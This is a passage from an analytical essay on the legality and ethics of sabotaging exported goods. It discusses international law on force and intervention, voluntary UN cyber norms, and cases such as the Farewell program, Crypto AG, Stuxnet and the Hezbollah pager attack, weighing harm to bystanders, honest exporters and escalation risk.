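A state that suffers a use of force does not always have the right to respond with force. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, which give the victim a right of self-defense. Exporting a few sabotaged turbines would probably fall short of that. The United States rejects the distinction and claims a right of self-defense against any unlawful use of force, so it could claim the right to respond to the same sabotage with force.

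Sabotage that falls short of force may still be unlawful intervention, which means coercing another state in matters it is free to decide for itself. In the same 1986 judgment, the court declined to treat an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention. A state may therefore usually refuse to sell turbines, but selling turbines it has built to fail is harder to defend.

Secret sabotage may not count as coercion, however, because a government that does not know it is under pressure cannot give in to it. Britain's attorney general argued in 2022 that depriving a state of control over its own affairs can also be coercion, which would cover sabotage better. Even on this view, Iran's case is complicated, because the UN Security Council had ordered it in 2006 to suspend uranium enrichment. An opponent could say that Iran was therefore not free to decide the matter, though that would still not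 give individual states permission to break its centrifuges.

States also disagree about whether violating another state's sovereignty is unlawful by itself. Britain has said it knows of no separate rule against this for cyber operations, while France considers that a cyberattack with effects on its territory can break such a rule. Sabotaged exports make the question harder because the saboteur may alter the goods at home and let the buyer carry them across the border.

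### Voluntary norms

In 2015, a group of UN experts agreed on 11 norms for how states should use information technology. Under one of them, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain and seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions", as quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm I*. A later UN text, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, adds that states should develop cooperative measures and encourage people to report vulnerabilities.

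The norm closely fits the pagers and Crypto AG's machines, but UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026) describes all 11 norms as voluntary and non-binding. Under the norm, states should prevent hidden functions, but it does not plainly prohibit them from planting any. A government could also claim that a function that disables only stolen goods is not "harmful". The norm would not cover a turbine made of weak metal, because a turbine isn't information technology.

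The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group that included former officials and industry experts, proposed a more direct norm in 2018. It said that neither states nor private actors should tamper with products in development or production, or allow others to do so, if this could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. The commission accepted that a state might still tamper with a few devices to spy on a particular target.

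This condition separates a flaw in a whole product line from a single altered shipment. That distinction is sensible for protecting the internet but is a poor measure of human harm. The pagers went to one customer and did not threaten the stability of any network, so the attack might have satisfied the commission's condition even though it wounded thousands of people.

In 2026, a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism replaced the UN's temporary groups. Chile raised attacks on supply chains at the forum's first organizational session in March, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*. At the first substantive session in July, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reported. Only China stressed that developing the rules further was as important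 as carrying out the existing ones, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Smaller groups on particular themes were due to meet from December 7 to 11.

A binding treaty would remove the excuse that the norm is voluntary, but it would not make hidden functions easier to find, and a government willing to deceive its customers might deceive inspectors too.

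### Thieves and bystanders

The Farewell program has an unusually simple moral defense, which is that thieves cannot complain when the goods they steal are defective. Nobody had promised Line X working chips, and the Soviets could have avoided the loss by not stealing. This defense seems sufficient if the only result is that a stolen computer fails.

Theft does not by itself justify injuring the thief. In *Katko v. Briney*, a couple rigged a shotgun in an empty farmhouse to fire at intruders, and it badly wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. In 1971, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld his award of damages because people may not use a deadly trap just to protect property. States can cite more serious interests than protecting property, such as slowing a hostile weapons program, but those interests then have to justify the danger, and the theft adds little to the justification.

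The defense is even weaker when sabotage harms third parties. Welders working on a Soviet pipeline and families who relied on its gas for heat had stolen nothing. In the column reprinted by the Taipei Times, Safire praised the supposed pipeline sabotage and wrote that it had caused "no casualties known", because the blast took place in the Siberian wilderness. A program that raises the pressure in a pipe would do so whether or not a repair crew was nearby. Even if American software did cause an explosion, the lack of known casualties would have owed more to the location than to any precaution Reed described.

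Saboteurs can reduce this danger by choosing a payload that wastes money instead of releasing energy. A simulation that gives false results or a chip that stops working may endanger nobody. But the saboteur still has to know where the victim will use it, because a faulty chip that would do little harm in a payroll computer could kill patients in a hospital.

### Whether sabotage replaces bombing

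Defenders of sabotage often compare it with an air strike. If a government would otherwise bomb the building that contains the centrifuges, breaking them is clearly better for the people inside. But because sabotage is cheap and deniable, a government may also use it when it would otherwise have done nothing.

Suppose an air strike would kill 200 people and sabotage would kill 10. Sabotage saves lives on average only if it reduces the chance of the air strike by more than 5 percentage points, since 5 percent of 200 is 10. If the government would bomb in 30 percent of such crises without sabotage and 20 percent with it, sabotage lowers the expected number of deaths from 60 to 50, including the 10 it causes. If sabotage lowers the chance of bombing only to 28 percent, the expected number rises to 66.

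The pager operation did not prevent a bombing campaign. In the days that followed, Israeli air strikes killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon, many of them civilians, according to CBS News. One of the former agents called the operation the tipping point of the war. It may have shortened the war, but we can't know how the war would have gone without it.

A government may also rush to use a hidden weapon if it fears discovery. According to Finucane, three unnamed American officials told Axios that Israel set off the pagers because it feared Hezbollah had discovered the alteration. The agents gave CBS News a similar account. Unlike a missile, a rigged pager stops being useful once its owner becomes suspicious. Cohen and Shany thought the timing legally unimportant because Hezbollah had fired more than 8,000 rockets at Israel over the previous year. Those attacks support Israel's claim that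 it had grounds to act, but fear of discovery still seems to have influenced the timing.

### What honest exporters lose

The law of war allows ruses such as false radio messages and dummy tanks. Deception through trade also affects people outside the conflict, because buyers of similar products have to trust sellers they don't know. CIVIC (2024), which works to protect civilians in war, condemned turning communication devices into explosives, saying that civilians widely use such devices and should be able to consider them safe. One of the former agents said that people in Lebanon were afraid to turn on their air conditioners the next day. Taiwan's foreign ministry had to assure the public that pagers exported from Taiwan did not explode.

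Exporters who had no part in the sabotage bear most of the losses from this distrust. For example, if an industry exports $10 billion of equipment a year and a scandal leads buyers to take 2 percent of their orders elsewhere, the industry loses $200 million a year in sales. Nvidia made a similar argument when it denied that its AI chips had backdoors, saying that building them in would weaken everyone's security and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in that trust, but other exporters share it.

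How much trust sabotage destroys probably depends on whether the goods were stolen or bought openly. If the KGB learned that stolen computers were unreliable, it had a reason to distrust stolen goods, but buyers who dealt openly with the manufacturer had less reason to worry and might even have felt safer for having paid. Crypto AG's customers, by contrast, had bought openly, and the company's owners were denying them the secrecy they had paid for. Sabotage of lawful sales is harder to justify because it punishes buyers for trusting the seller, and the saboteur cannot argue that they stole the goods.

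A supplier used without its knowledge has grounds for complaint even if the buyer is an enemy. Gold Apollo let its name be used on a product that it says it did not make, and the saleswoman unknowingly delivered weapons to an armed group that might have blamed her. Only a supplier that knows about the plan can refuse to take part, protect its staff and keep the altered goods away from other customers. But involving the supplier makes a leak more likely, so a saboteur may prefer not to ask.

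The goods can also end up with people the saboteur never meant to harm. A Hezbollah official told Mroue and El Deeb that the group had ordered 15,000 pagers, received 8,000 and distributed nearly half of those. Turkish officials intercepted others days after the attack, when Hezbollah warned them. Rigged devices had therefore been passing through a country outside the conflict, where customs and freight workers presumably handled them without knowing the danger. According to the agents, Mossad's high prices kept other buyers away, but high prices are a weak safeguard because someone who urgently wants the product may pay them.

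Sabotage is easier to justify when its trigger is narrow. Stuxnet infected many other computers, but its creators built it to do damage only at Natanz. The owners of those other computers still had to find and remove it, which is a real harm, though a much smaller one than physical damage. The case against using a flaw is very strong when the saboteur cannot control where it will spread and it could injure whoever receives it.

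Outside the Beltway's *Pager Bombs and Just War* reports that Michael Walzer argued in the New York Times that the pager bombs had no place in a just war. Walzer is a leading just war theorist who defends Israel's right to respond to Hamas's attack of October 2023. One can accept his conclusion without rejecting all sabotage of exports, because a false blueprint deceives an enemy who wants a weapon, while a bomb inside a pager may go off at home and hurt bystanders.

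### A blast that looks like war

Reed claimed that the pipeline explosion alarmed American air defense officers, and in Safire's version they first feared a nuclear detonation. The claim is unconfirmed, but the danger it describes is plausible, because few people know about a covert operation, and the officers who have to interpret a sudden blast may not be among them.

In Reed's story, Weiss could reassure his colleagues, but Soviet officers would have had no such reassurance. They might have suspected an attack or, as the KGB's Pchelintsev said of the fire near Tobolsk, blamed the builders. Secret sabotage can keep the peace if the victim takes it for an accident, because there is then nobody to retaliate against. The victim is less likely to assume an accident as the damage grows, so a three-kiloton explosion in Siberia would be much more dangerous to leave unexplained than a worn-out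 bearing.

Once the victim discovers the sabotage, uncertainty can cause fear instead of restraint. One of the former Mossad agents told CBS News that the agency had moved on to "the next thing" and that its enemies would have to keep guessing what it was. That may make them distrust their equipment, but it also gives them a reason to treat the next accidental explosion as an attack.
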